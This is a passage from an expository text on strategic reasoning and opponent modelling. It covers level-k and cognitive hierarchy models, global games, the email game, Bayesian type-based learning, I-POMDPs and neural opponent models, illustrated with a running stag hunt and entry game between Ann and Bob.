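| 5 and above | 2% | 0.58 to 0.59 | R |

In total, 59% of the players choose R, almost exactly the 60% in the mixed equilibrium, although no player has correct beliefs and only level 0 randomises. Players at each level exploit the imbalance left by the lower levels, which reduces it. In larger entry experiments, the number of entrants follows market demand closely even though the players can't communicate, a result that Daniel Kahneman said looked "like magic". Camerer and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain it.

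In the stag hunt, only half of the level-0 players, or 11% of all players, choose R. Larger groups make coordination harder still. In another stag hunt that Camerer and colleagues analyse, the risky action yields 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action yields x. A level-1 player assigns a probability of 1/2 to one random partner taking the risk, but only 1/4 to two random partners both doing so. If x is 0.4, pairs mostly take the risk and groups of three mostly play safe. In experiments, larger groups also ended up in the worse outcome more often.

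### How many steps people take

The guessing game in which the target is two thirds of the average is useful for measuring depth of reasoning because players at each level choose a different number. If level 0 players average 50, level 1 players choose about 33 and level 2 players about 22. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game in a classroom with groups of 15 to 18 people. The winner of each round received 20 German marks, about $13, and the players saw all the numbers after every round. In some sessions the target was instead half or four thirds of the average.

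In the first round, the average choice was 36.7 when the target was two thirds of the average and 27.1 when it was half. Nobody in those sessions chose 0, the only equilibrium. Almost half the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and only 6 to 10% of players went three steps or more. When the target was half the average, the best choice would have been about 13.5, close to the 12.5 that a level-2 player would choose. A player who chose 0, expecting the others to work out the equilibrium too, would have lost.

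People reason to similar depths in other games. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson had people play ten games with three actions each. They classified about a quarter of the players as level 1, half as level 2 and a quarter as equilibrium players, with almost nobody at level 0, according to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015). So level 0 may be mainly an assumption that higher-level players make about others.

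Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 estimates from other games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21. The cognitive hierarchy fitted these games better than equilibrium in every data set, but it failed badly in three of Stahl and Wilson's games, where many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of steps leads to.

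In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested the beliefs directly by asking one group of people to predict how another group had played. The predictors often expected a few naive players and others who best-respond to them. This supports Camerer and colleagues' assumption that people expect a mixture of levels over the plain level-k assumption that they expect a single level.

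### Where the level models are weak

All the predictions depend on how level 0 is assumed to play. If the 25 euros that both players get from R in the stag hunt stand out, and level 0 therefore plays R 70% of the time, level 1 and every higher level play R. In the entry game, the same change in level 0 switches the predictions for successive levels from R, L, R to L, R, L. Georganas and colleagues point out that a modeller who can choose level 0 freely can fit any data perfectly by setting level 0 equal to what people did. The choice therefore needs a justification from outside the data. For example, uniform play can be justified when no action stands out.

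Depth is also hard to infer from behaviour. A player at any level could choose L in the stag hunt, and a player who chooses R in the entry game could be at level 1, at level 3, or at level 0 and choosing R by chance. To measure the depth of language models, Zhang and Sarkar require games in which each level up to some maximum chooses a different action. They show that a simple bargaining game used in earlier tests fails this condition, because when each player claims whatever the other leaves, level 2 makes the same claim as level 0. They add that the games designed for a similar purpose in human experiments measure depth only up to about four, roughly the most that people reach.

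Even in games that separate the levels, a person's level may not be a lasting trait. Georganas and colleagues had 116 students play four "undercutting" games, in which a player wins by naming a number just below the opponent's, and six two-player guessing games. Students' levels were fairly stable across the undercutting games, but their level in one guessing game did not predict their level in the next, and levels in the two families of games were not correlated. Tests of intelligence, memory and strategic reasoning generally didn't predict levels either. When the researchers changed a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did, play hardly changed and very few students made that choice. This suggests that many of them weren't calculating best responses.

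Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, explain part of this instability. They propose that people reason as if they weighed the value of one more step of reasoning against the effort it takes, and then act on fewer steps if they think the opponent is less sophisticated. They tested this on 120 students in a two-player game. Each player names a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens, and players who name the same number get 10 extra each. The obvious choice is 20, the best response to it is 19, and each further step lowers the number by one until it reaches 11.

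The researchers divided the students by field of study or by their score on a puzzle test. Raising the bonus from 20 to 80 tokens leaves every best response unchanged, so students who reasoned to a fixed level would choose the same numbers. But the average number fell in every comparison, for example from 16.9 to 15.6 when humanities or low-scoring students played others in their own group. Changing the opponent's group had a smaller effect. Science and high-scoring students averaged 17.3 against one another and 17.7 against the other group, a difference that was weakly significant with the smaller bonus and not significant with the larger one. So an agent that infers a partner's depth of reasoning from a game with small stakes will probably underestimate that depth when more is at stake.

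For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these data predicted people's choices better than the leading behavioural theories. Using an interpretable version of the network, the researchers found that people's ability to best-respond and to reason about others depends on how complex the game is. A developer with enough data can therefore let the depth of reasoning and the error rate vary with the game instead of fixing one τ or one λ for all games.

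The running entry game suggests that, if τ is wrong, Ann can trust the model much more to predict a crowd than to predict Bob in particular. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ at only 0.73 for entry games. With that value, a level-3 player gives R a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.55 and switches to L, but the share of all players who choose R rises only from 59% to 60%.

### How doubt about the world can settle beliefs about others

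The theories described so far treat the payoffs as known. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, which they called *global games*. In coordination games, this added uncertainty can leave only one rationalizable action. The argument about Summers's lenders is an example with many players, and the stag hunt is a simpler one.

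Let w, the probability that the stag is there, be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Ann and Bob each receive an estimate of w with its own small error. If they both knew for certain that w was 0.9, R would be worth 23 to a player whose partner plays R, against 15 for L, so both playing R would be an equilibrium. With the errors, that equilibrium disappears:

1. A player whose estimate is clearly below 0.5 plays L, because L is then better whatever the other does.
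2. Suppose that everyone with an estimate below some value x plays L, and that Ann's estimate is exactly x. Her error is as likely to be high as low, and so is Bob's, so his estimate is at least as likely to be below x as above it. He therefore plays R with probability at most one half.
3. With q = 0.5, R is worth at most 15 to her even if the stag is certain to be there, and L is worth 17.5. A lower q widens the gap. She plays L, and so would a player whose estimate is slightly above x.
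4. The value x can therefore always move up a little, and it never stops before the top of the range.

So both players choose L at every estimate, including those that make the stag almost certain. The size of the errors doesn't matter as long as they are small. The reasoning starts from states in which L is obviously right, though these may be very unlikely, and extends to higher estimates because each player has to consider that their partner's estimate may be slightly lower than their own.

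This result depends on the belief of one half. In a symmetric game with two actions, game theorists call an equilibrium *risk-dominant* if its action is the best response to a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In the running stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is L, because the break-even point of 0.6 is above one half. If the payoffs varied so widely that R was obviously right in some states, the same argument would also run downward from those states, and the two chains of reasoning would meet where a player with q = 0.5 is indifferent. Level-k reasoning with a uniform level 0 leads to L for the same reason, as does the path of logit equilibria that starts from random play. Camerer and colleagues note that in games like this people tend to choose the risk-dominant action over the one that would pay everyone more.

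The result holds only if the players' private estimates are accurate compared with what they know in common. If both had read a reliable forecast of w = 0.9 and Ann then received an estimate of 0.6, she would conclude that her estimate was probably too low and that Bob's was probably higher. The chain of reasoning could stop there, and both playing R could be an equilibrium again. The argument also relies on each player wanting to match the other. In the entry game, expecting the other player to play L is a reason to play R, so L can't spread from one estimate to the next.

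### When messages don't help

Ann could tell Bob that the stag is there, but in 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described a game in which this remedy fails. In a stag hunt version of his game, only Ann sees whether the stag is there. If it is, her computer emails Bob's, which automatically confirms receipt. Her computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a small probability δ of being lost. The players see how many messages their own computer has sent, and then choose.

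If Bob has received nothing, the stag is probably missing and he plays L. Now suppose the stag is there and Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability δ, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with probability (1 − δ)δ. The first is slightly more likely, so she thinks Bob has probably received nothing and will play L. Her q is below one half, but she needs 0.6, so she plays L too. If Bob's computer has sent one reply and received nothing more, he reasons the same way about her, and the same argument applies after any number of messages.

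In a global game, the players are unsure about the stag itself. Here, after a few messages, both know that it is there, and each knows that the other knows. They still fail to coordinate because this chain of knowledge about each other's knowledge stops after a finite number of steps. A single message with no confirmations would work better. Ann could play R after sending it and Bob after receiving it, since her q would be 1 − δ and his would be 1. In principle, two AI agents that automatically acknowledge every acknowledgement could reason their way to rejecting a deal that they would have accepted after one unconfirmed message.

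People probably wouldn't reach L. If their computers have exchanged twenty messages, reaching it takes about twenty steps of reasoning, and few people take more than three or four. The global game's prediction is more robust to shallow reasoning, because a player who best-responds to q = 0.5 reaches L in one step.

### Which hypotheses to use

The theories give Ann these values of q:

| Hypothesis about Bob | q in the stag hunt | q in the entry game |
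|---|---|---|
| Rationalizability | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Equilibrium | 0, 0.6 or 1 | 0, 0.6 or 1 |
| Logit response, λ = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

To predict what people will do when they play a game for the first time, Ann can reasonably start with a cognitive hierarchy model that has an average of one to two steps of reasoning and some random error. She should raise the average if the stakes are high or the players are experts. She should also check whether anything about the game makes one action stand out to a player who isn't thinking strategically.

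Equilibrium is a suitable hypothesis for players who have had time to learn or who share a convention about which equilibrium to expect. In Nagel's sessions with targets below the average, choices fell towards the equilibrium of 0 as players gained experience over the four rounds, although the most common depth of reasoning, measured from the previous round's average, stayed at two steps. Quantal response is more useful for experienced players who still make mistakes, provided that λ is estimated from related games rather than from the one Ann wants to predict.

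The global-games answer is a good default when the players gain by acting alike and have separate, slightly inaccurate readings of the same facts, as two trading programs with different data feeds might. Against an unfamiliar program, Ann may have no stronger basis for prediction than rationalizability, and even that assumes that she knows the program's goals and that it pursues them competently. She can then keep several hypotheses and use the program's behaviour to choose between them.

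The choice of hypotheses needs more care in some games than in others. In the entry game, both theories that give a single value for q put it close to 0.6. At that value L and R are each worth about 17 euros, so a better model of Bob would gain Ann very little on average. In the stag hunt, she loses 10 euros if she assumes Bob is cautious when he always plays R, and 15 euros if she assumes he always plays R when he is cautious.

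## Learning another agent's policy from its behaviour

Suppose Ann has narrowed Bob down to two types. A bold Bob plays R in the stag hunt with probability 0.9, and a cautious Bob plays it with probability 0.3. She considers the types equally likely, so her q is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is the break-even point, where both gambles are worth 17 euros, so she needs evidence from Bob's play to prefer either action.

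### Updating a belief one move at a time

After each of Bob's moves, Ann multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that the type gave to that move. She then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the types' predictions into a new q.

| | Bob is bold | Bob is cautious | Ann's q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any move | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| After one R | 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 | 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 | 0.75 |
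| After one L | 0.05/0.40 = 0.125 | 0.35/0.40 = 0.875 | 0.375 |

After seeing an R, she plays R, because the wide gamble is worth 20 euros and the narrow one 16.25. After seeing an L, she plays L, because the narrow gamble is worth about 18.1 euros and the wide one 12.5. She has a 0.6 probability of seeing an R, so watching one round raises her expected payoff from 17 to 19.25 euros. Knowing his type for certain would raise it to 20.75.

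Each R triples the odds that Bob is bold, and each L divides them by seven. If he plays R in nine of the first ten rounds, the odds reach about 2,800 to 1. Ann learns Bob's policy quickly because it is on her list and never changes.

### Counting moves

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the player counts how often the opponent has taken each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and best-responds to them in the current round. The method needs no list of opponent types and only one counter per action, but it ignores the order of the moves and what led to them.

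In the prisoner's dilemma, the copier repeats Ann's previous move, so the counts only reflect how often she has cooperated herself. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) also uses a version that keeps separate counts for each pair of moves in the previous round. An agent using this version would learn to predict the copier perfectly, but it would still defect every time because it considers only the current round, where defecting always gives a higher payoff.

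Two agents using fictitious play can also mislead each other. Suppose both play the entry game, start with the same counts and break ties in the same way. They then make the same choice in every round, switching from R to L when the frequency of R rises above 0.6 and back when it falls below. The frequency settles at 0.6, as in the mixed equilibrium. But players earn more when they choose differently, and these two never do, so they average 11 euros each instead of 17.

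### Planning against a list of types

Albrecht and colleagues study a more flexible approach, the *type-based method*. A type can be any program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each action, so the copier and a player who learns are both types. The agent updates its belief over the types as Ann did, then plans ahead by expanding a tree of possible futures and updating its belief along each branch. It chooses the action with the highest expected payoff over the whole tree.

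An agent that has the copier on its list can therefore work out that defecting now will lower its later payoffs. It also needs no separate rule for exploring, because the tree includes what each action would reveal. However, the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Two players with two actions each produce four outcomes per round, so a tree ten rounds deep has more than a million branches. Practical versions limit the depth or sample some of the branches.

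Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the true type is on the list, has a positive prior probability and stays fixed, the agent's predictions eventually become correct, but the agent may never identify the type. In one of their examples, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the partner switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An agent that always cooperates never learns which type it faces. If the agent starts from even odds, defects once and triggers the switch, the probability it assigns to the 0.5 type rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types behave identically from then on.

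The prior can matter even when the agent quickly identifies the other player's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting priors in 78 repeated games, which cover every distinct way that two players with two actions each can strictly rank the four outcomes. The agent's list always contained ten types, including the true one. The agent often found the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but the prior could affect its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponent's reactions to those moves changed how the rest of the game was played.

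One prior gave more weight to types against which the agent could earn a lot. The agent consistently earned more with this prior than with a uniform one, although the prior did not affect which type the opponent was. So a uniform prior is not a neutral choice when the other agent responds to what it sees.

### Including other agents in the hidden state

The type-based method, as Albrecht and colleagues define it, assumes that the agent sees the state of the world and everyone's actions. In 2005, Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi dropped this assumption in the *interactive partially observable Markov decision process*, or I-POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent receives only noisy signals about the state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. In an I-POMDP, the agent keeps a probability for each combination of a world state and a model of the other agents.

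Suppose the stag is there with probability 0.8 and only Bob can see whether it is. If it is missing, he plays L whatever his type. If it is there, the bold and cautious types play as before. When Ann sees him play L, her probabilities change like this:

| | Bob is bold | Bob is cautious |
|---|---|---|
| The stag is there | 0.40 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.54 |
| The stag is missing | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.10 → 0.19 |

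One move has changed her beliefs about both the world and Bob. The probability that the stag is missing rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and the probability that Bob is bold falls from 0.5 to 0.27. She also can't store the two beliefs separately any more, because the probability that Bob is bold now depends on whether the stag is there. If it is there, that probability is 0.125. If it is missing, she learns nothing about his type from his L, so the probability is still 0.5.

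A model of Bob can also contain his beliefs about the stag and about Ann, including her beliefs about him. Designers keep this nesting finite by ending it at a chosen depth with a model that does not reason about others, much like level 0 in level-k reasoning. Even without nesting, a world with 100 states and three partners, each with ten possible models, has 100,000 combinations. Albrecht and colleagues note that I-POMDPs need much more computation because they are so general, and that they usually assume fixed types. I-POMDPs can also go wrong if the chosen depth is too shallow or if no candidate model fits the real partner.

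### Neural opponent models

Developers can also train a neural network on play against many opponents instead of listing types. The network compresses the agent's observations into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers that summarises the opponent, and the agent's policy uses the embedding as an extra input. To make the embedding informative, developers train the network to predict something about the opponent. LIAM (2021) predicts the opponent's current observation and next action, while OMG (2024) predicts a future state of the game.

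*Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for opponents that behave erratically. One part of a network predicts the opponent's exact behaviour, and another predicts a probability distribution over it, meant to capture chance. The method combines the two predictions to reduce the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge of the opponent's pattern. A separate network predicts the agent's next observation and reward, because an erratic opponent also makes the world harder to predict.

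The method was tested in a cooperative game, a competitive game and a game with mixed motives. The simulated opponents followed the quantal response model, in which a higher λ means fewer errors. They took an unexpected action 60.4% of the time at λ = 1, 35.1% at λ = 2 and 0.43% at λ = 7. At λ = 1 and λ = 2, the method earned more than all four baselines: an agent with no opponent model, a method that classifies opponents, one that reasons recursively about them, and LIAM. Its lead grew as the opponents became more random.

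The method also did better than the remaining baselines in the cooking game Overcooked, where the recursive method failed to train. The partners were programs built from recordings of human play. Both sets of tests show that the agent copes better with noise, but not that it can detect when its model of an opponent is wrong, because its policy receives an embedding instead of an explicit level of confidence.

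In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) argue that no single prediction target suits every task. Their method, MIX, trains four networks to predict the opponent's next action, the opponent's current observation, the future state of the game and the agent's own future rewards. A fifth network learns how to weight the embeddings from these four. Predicting rewards resembles Ann's reasoning, since Bob matters to her only through his effect on her payoff.

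They compared MIX with LIAM, OMG, an action-predicting method called MeLIBA and an agent without an opponent model:

- **Simplified poker:** MIX and LIAM both beat the other methods.
- **Predator and prey:** MIX did best overall, while OMG sometimes did worse than having no opponent model.
- **Collecting food on a grid:** OMG matched MIX when the opponents were similar to one another, and was slightly ahead against new opponents in the least varied set.
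- **Football against six opponents:** MIX clearly did best, averaged over 20 training runs.

No single embedding was the most important in all four games. In the first three, a simple classifier could identify the agent's opponent from the combined embedding much more often than by chance. So the network had learned something like a set of opponent types without being given one.

MIX took 5.2 milliseconds per decision and 4.3 hours to train, compared with 1.8 milliseconds and 3.2 hours for the agent without an opponent model. MeLIBA took 25.6 hours to train. The opponents' policies were fixed, and the new opponents came from the same procedures as the training ones, but rewards still generally fell for every method against new opponents.

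| Method | What it needs | What it represents | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | The other's past actions | A frequency for each action | Almost none | Misses patterns and reactions |
| Type-based method | The full history and a list of types | A probability for each type | Planning, exponential in depth | The true type is not on the list |
| I-POMDP | Noisy signals, a model of the world and models of the others | A probability for each combination of state and models | Combinations multiply with each agent and level of nesting | Too large to solve, or no model fits |
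| Neural model | Own observations, and usually the opponents' data during training | An embedding | Hours of training | Opponents differ from those in training |

### Working with unfamiliar partners

In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, without arranging anything in advance. It can't assume that they share its conventions, use the same learning method or aim for the same equilibrium, and it may have only a few rounds to learn.

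*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015) uses the type-based method. The agent does not know its partners' types, so its designer supplies a list of plausible ones. The agent chooses the best response to its beliefs about which of these types its partners have. It does not try to reach an equilibrium, because that would require assumptions about its partners, such as perfect rationality, that are hard to justify for strangers.

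According to Albrecht and colleagues, designers can get the list of types from experts, generate it automatically from the rules of the game, or extract it from records of past play. They also mention earlier tests of the method in a food-collecting game and in simple games against people. In the tests with people, the designers allowed for people switching between several simple types, which was easier than writing one complicated type.

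A good list of types lets an agent predict a partner's behaviour in new situations from a little evidence, because each type specifies what the partner would do in every situation. But the predictions also depend on how the designer described the types. Suppose Bob usually plays R in stag hunts. The type "usually takes the wide gamble" predicts that he will play L in the entry game, while "usually picks the option labelled R" predicts R. Both types predict R in stag hunts, so more stag hunts can't help Ann decide between them.

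### When the true policy is not on the list

Suppose Bob alternates between R and L, so he is neither bold nor cautious. Each pair of moves multiplies Ann's odds that he is bold by 3 × 1/7 = 3/7. After ten rounds, she is almost 99% sure that he is cautious. She plays L from then on and averages 17.5 euros per round, although she could have predicted every move and averaged 22.5.

Her confidence is misleading because Bayesian updating only compares the types on the list with one another. Albrecht and colleagues write that such beliefs "are no measure of truth". She has good evidence that "cautious" fits better than "bold", but none that it fits well.

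How much a wrong list of types matters depends on the task. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the agent only has to match its action once. An agent with two wrong types, "always R" and "L, R, R, repeated", succeeds in the second round because both types correctly predict R. An agent whose only type is "R, L, repeated" expects to succeed in every round but never does.

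To detect such errors, the agent can test a type separately instead of comparing it with other types. Albrecht and colleagues propose scoring how well the observed moves fit the type, then comparing that score with the scores of move sequences generated by the type. The agent rejects the type if the score of the observed moves would be very unusual for it.

The choice of score matters. After 20 rounds of alternation, Bob has played R ten times. The probability that a cautious player would play R at least that often is about 5%, so the count is only mildly suspicious. But the probability that a cautious player would alternate perfectly for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. No known score catches every kind of error, so Albrecht and colleagues combine several.

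An agent that rejects every type on its list can try new types or fall back on a cautious default, such as the action with the best worst case. Its designer can also include a general learning method on the list from the start. In Bob's case, a method that counts his actions separately for each possible previous round would soon predict him perfectly, and Ann's belief would shift towards that method.

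### When the other agent changes or learns

If Bob plays boldly for 50 rounds and then becomes cautious, those early rounds mislead Ann, and she needs about 38 more on average before she considers the two types equally likely again. Until her q falls below 0.6, she keeps playing R, which is worth 11 euros per round against a cautious Bob instead of 18.5.

She can react faster if she assumes from the start that Bob may change type, say with a 2% chance in each round. Her confidence then stays low enough for new evidence to shift it, and two L's in a row are enough to make her play L. But this also causes false alarms, because a Bob who is still bold will occasionally play L twice in a row by chance.

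Albrecht and colleagues analyse another remedy, which adds the probabilities that a type gave to the observed moves instead of multiplying them. The standard method fails if Bob switches between a type that always plays L and one that always plays R, since each type soon gets probability zero. Adding gives each type a probability that matches the share of rounds in which Bob uses it. But it works reliably only if the types eventually become predictable and choose different actions. With Ann's two types and a Bob who is always bold, adding would give the bold type a probability of only 0.71 even after thousands of rounds, and her q would stay near 0.72 instead of approaching 0.9.

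These remedies treat Bob's changes as random, but if he is learning, he changes in response to what Ann does. When agents learn at the same time, the best policy for each keeps changing (Chalkiadakis, Akasiadis and colleagues, 2025, *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling*). More data may then not help Ann, because the older data describe a policy Bob no longer follows.

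Ann could instead model how Bob learns. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues describe methods that predict an opponent's strategy in the next episode from the previous ones. Other methods, known as *opponent shaping*, account for how an agent's own changes will affect what its opponent learns. Both kinds of method require repeated meetings with the same opponent. If Bob is also modelling how Ann learns, she again faces the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

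### What a prior must contain

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever, see one another's actions, and best-respond to their beliefs. They showed that if the players' priors contain a grain of truth, the condition that Meulemans and colleagues also need, the players' predictions become accurate and their play comes close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this result.

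The prior probability of the others' real policies can be tiny, as long as it isn't zero. If Ann gave the bold type a prior of one in a million and Bob was bold, she would need about 17 rounds on average to reach even odds. If she gave it zero, no amount of evidence could raise it. The two fictitious players in the entry game lacked a grain of truth, because each allowed only for opponents who play R with some constant probability, while the real opponent reacted to the history of play.

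Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which the condition holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose every policy on the players' lists cooperates until a chosen round, or until someone else defects if that happens sooner, and defects from then on. If Ann is sure that Bob will start to defect in round 10, and she values later rounds almost as much as the current one, she should start to defect in round 9, and that policy is also on the list. Whatever the players believe about one another, their best responses are on the list too.

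Larger sets usually lose this property. In matching pennies, if Ann learned to predict Bob's coin she would win nearly every round, and if Bob learned to predict Ann's he would. They can't both succeed, so if both use deterministic rules, at least one of them must be using a rule that the other fails to learn. In 1997, John Nachbar generalised this difficulty. He proved that in many repeated games, no set of policies can have all of these properties:

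- The players learn to predict one another.
- The set still contains a policy after a simple change, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomised policy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a policy in the set that is close to a best response.

In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoided this result by giving all players access to a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A player can ask whether a program will produce a given output with probability above some value p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

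This helps, for example, when a program queries the oracle about which of its two outputs is more likely and then produces the other one. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, each output has a probability of one half and neither answer is wrong. Players in matching pennies can likewise correctly predict the probabilities of one another's moves while the moves remain random. The resulting set of policies contains every computable policy and best responses to beliefs over the set. It avoids Nachbar's result because it lacks the third property on his list.

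Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, report that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof for players who know the game they are repeating. They also prove that when players don't know the game, and may not know that other players exist, the probability that each is playing nearly a best response approaches 1 if they use *Thompson sampling*. In this method, an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while and then draws again. This makes the agent explore where an ordinary Bayesian player might consider exploring too dangerous.

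The policies for unknown games are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce better and better approximations to them but can't determine how close it has come. Meulemans and colleagues' predictor deals with a similar problem for agents that also predict themselves. Neither result gives a practical algorithm with a known number of rounds.

Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players share the same oracle. When several answers would be consistent, the oracle determines which one everyone expects, so sharing it is a kind of prior coordination. They suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single system. It is much less plausible in ad hoc teamwork, where the partners have arranged nothing in advance.

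Even with a grain of truth, the players may reach a poor equilibrium. If Ann and Bob care mainly about the current round and each starts out fairly sure that the other is cautious, both play L. Seeing the other play L confirms each player's belief, so they continue to earn 20 euros per round instead of 25.

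## Finding out which source a surprise came from

Ann and Bob now run joint projects. A project succeeds only if Bob contributes (probability q) and the equipment works (probability s). If the two are independent, the success rate is qs. Ann expected nearly every project to succeed, but only half of them do. Perhaps Bob contributes half the time and the equipment always works (q = 0.5, s = 1), or perhaps he always contributes and the equipment fails half the time (q = 1, s = 0.5).

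If Ann sees only the outcomes, more projects won't help her tell the two explanations apart. The probability of k successes in n projects is proportional to (qs)<sup>k</sup>(1 − qs)<sup>n−k</sup>, which depends on q and s only through their product. Both explanations fit any record equally well, so even after a million projects she should still give them the odds she started with. Statisticians say that q and s are not *identified*.

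The difference matters when Ann tries to fix the problem. A contract that raises q to 0.9 if it is lower would increase the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 if Bob is the cause, but would change nothing if the equipment is. New equipment with s = 0.9 would produce the same increase only if the equipment is the cause.

### Evidence that separates partner and equipment

Watching Bob would settle the matter the next time a project fails. If he contributed, the equipment isn't perfect, and if he didn't, he doesn't always contribute.

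The possibilities are rarely so extreme. A more realistic pair is a careless Bob with good equipment (q = 0.6, s = 0.9) and a reliable Bob with poor equipment (q = 0.9, s = 0.6). Both give a success rate of 0.54. Ann can compare them by running the equipment without Bob:

| Evidence | Probability if Bob is careless | Probability if the equipment is poor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 successes in 100 joint projects | 0.080 | 0.080 | 1 |
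| Equipment works 9 times in 10 alone | 0.387 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| Equipment works 6 times in 10 alone | 0.011 | 0.251 | 0.04 |

Ten runs of the equipment can therefore tell her more than any number of joint projects.

She could also change one factor and keep the other, for example by working with Bob on a different machine. If they succeed 90% of the time there and 50% of the time on the old machine, q must be at least 0.9, because s can't exceed 1. The old machine's reliability is then between 0.5 and 0.56. But if they succeed half the time on both machines, she learns only that the machines are equally reliable. These comparisons give only ratios, since halving every partner's q and doubling every machine's s would leave all the success rates the same. To estimate q and s themselves, Ann needs at least one direct measurement or a success rate close to 1. She must also assume Bob behaves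 the same way on both machines.

Knowing q and s isn't enough to identify the cause of a particular failure. With a careless Bob and good equipment, 46% of projects fail. Only Bob is at fault in 78% of these failures, and only the equipment is in 13%. In the other 9% both are at fault, and fixing just one would not have saved the project.

Developers have a similar problem with teams of language models that pass work to one another. *BLADE* (2026) separates the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. It checks how each agent used what it received, and reports evidence instead of assigning fixed blame. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures in these teams often have several defensible explanations. Language models attributed failures well when the researchers sampled them several times and accepted more than one answer.

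### Mistakes and intentions

Seeing Bob's action may not be enough either, because he may have intended a different one. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance flips each player's intended action with probability ε. If Ann's probability that Bob means to cooperate is p, then after seeing him defect it falls to

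pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

If ε = 0.1 and Ann was 95% sure of Bob's good intentions, she is still 68% sure after one defection. If she was 80% sure, she drops to 31%. She should attribute the defection to error only if her prior confidence p was above 1 − ε.

Mahadew and Shock built an agent that keeps beliefs about its partner's intentions, and compared it with one that takes executed actions at face value. Against tit for tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better until the noise reached 25%, where the two were about equal. Against a copy of itself, it did better at 5% noise, but its cooperation collapsed between 10% and 15%, and it then scored below the simpler agent. An agent that retaliates after an error does intend to defect, so its partner correctly infers hostility and retaliates too, which can make a spiral of retaliation worse.

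Forgiveness is also a disadvantage against partners that are easy to exploit. One such partner was a program that repeats its move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Both agents learned to exploit it, but the forgiving agent took longer and scored slightly less.

A simpler approach is to ignore isolated surprises. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) explains that the program DBS describes its opponent with deterministic rules and disregards occasional violations, which may be noise. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that DBS had the best median payoff in a tournament where 5% of actions were flipped.

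### Why learning agents make the world look unstable

So far q and s have been constant. If Bob is learning, q changes over time, and the world's rules will seem to change to an agent that doesn't model him. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can change even if the environment and the agent's policy stay fixed.

Other learners can also distort an agent's estimate of its own ignorance. A common method is to train an *ensemble*, a set of networks that each estimate the value of an action, and to treat disagreement among them as a reason to explore. When Danino and Shimkin made the agents in a predator-and-prey game act more randomly, the variance of the ensemble's estimates rose by 44%. An agent that explores where the variance is high would therefore spend more time investigating its partners' randomness.

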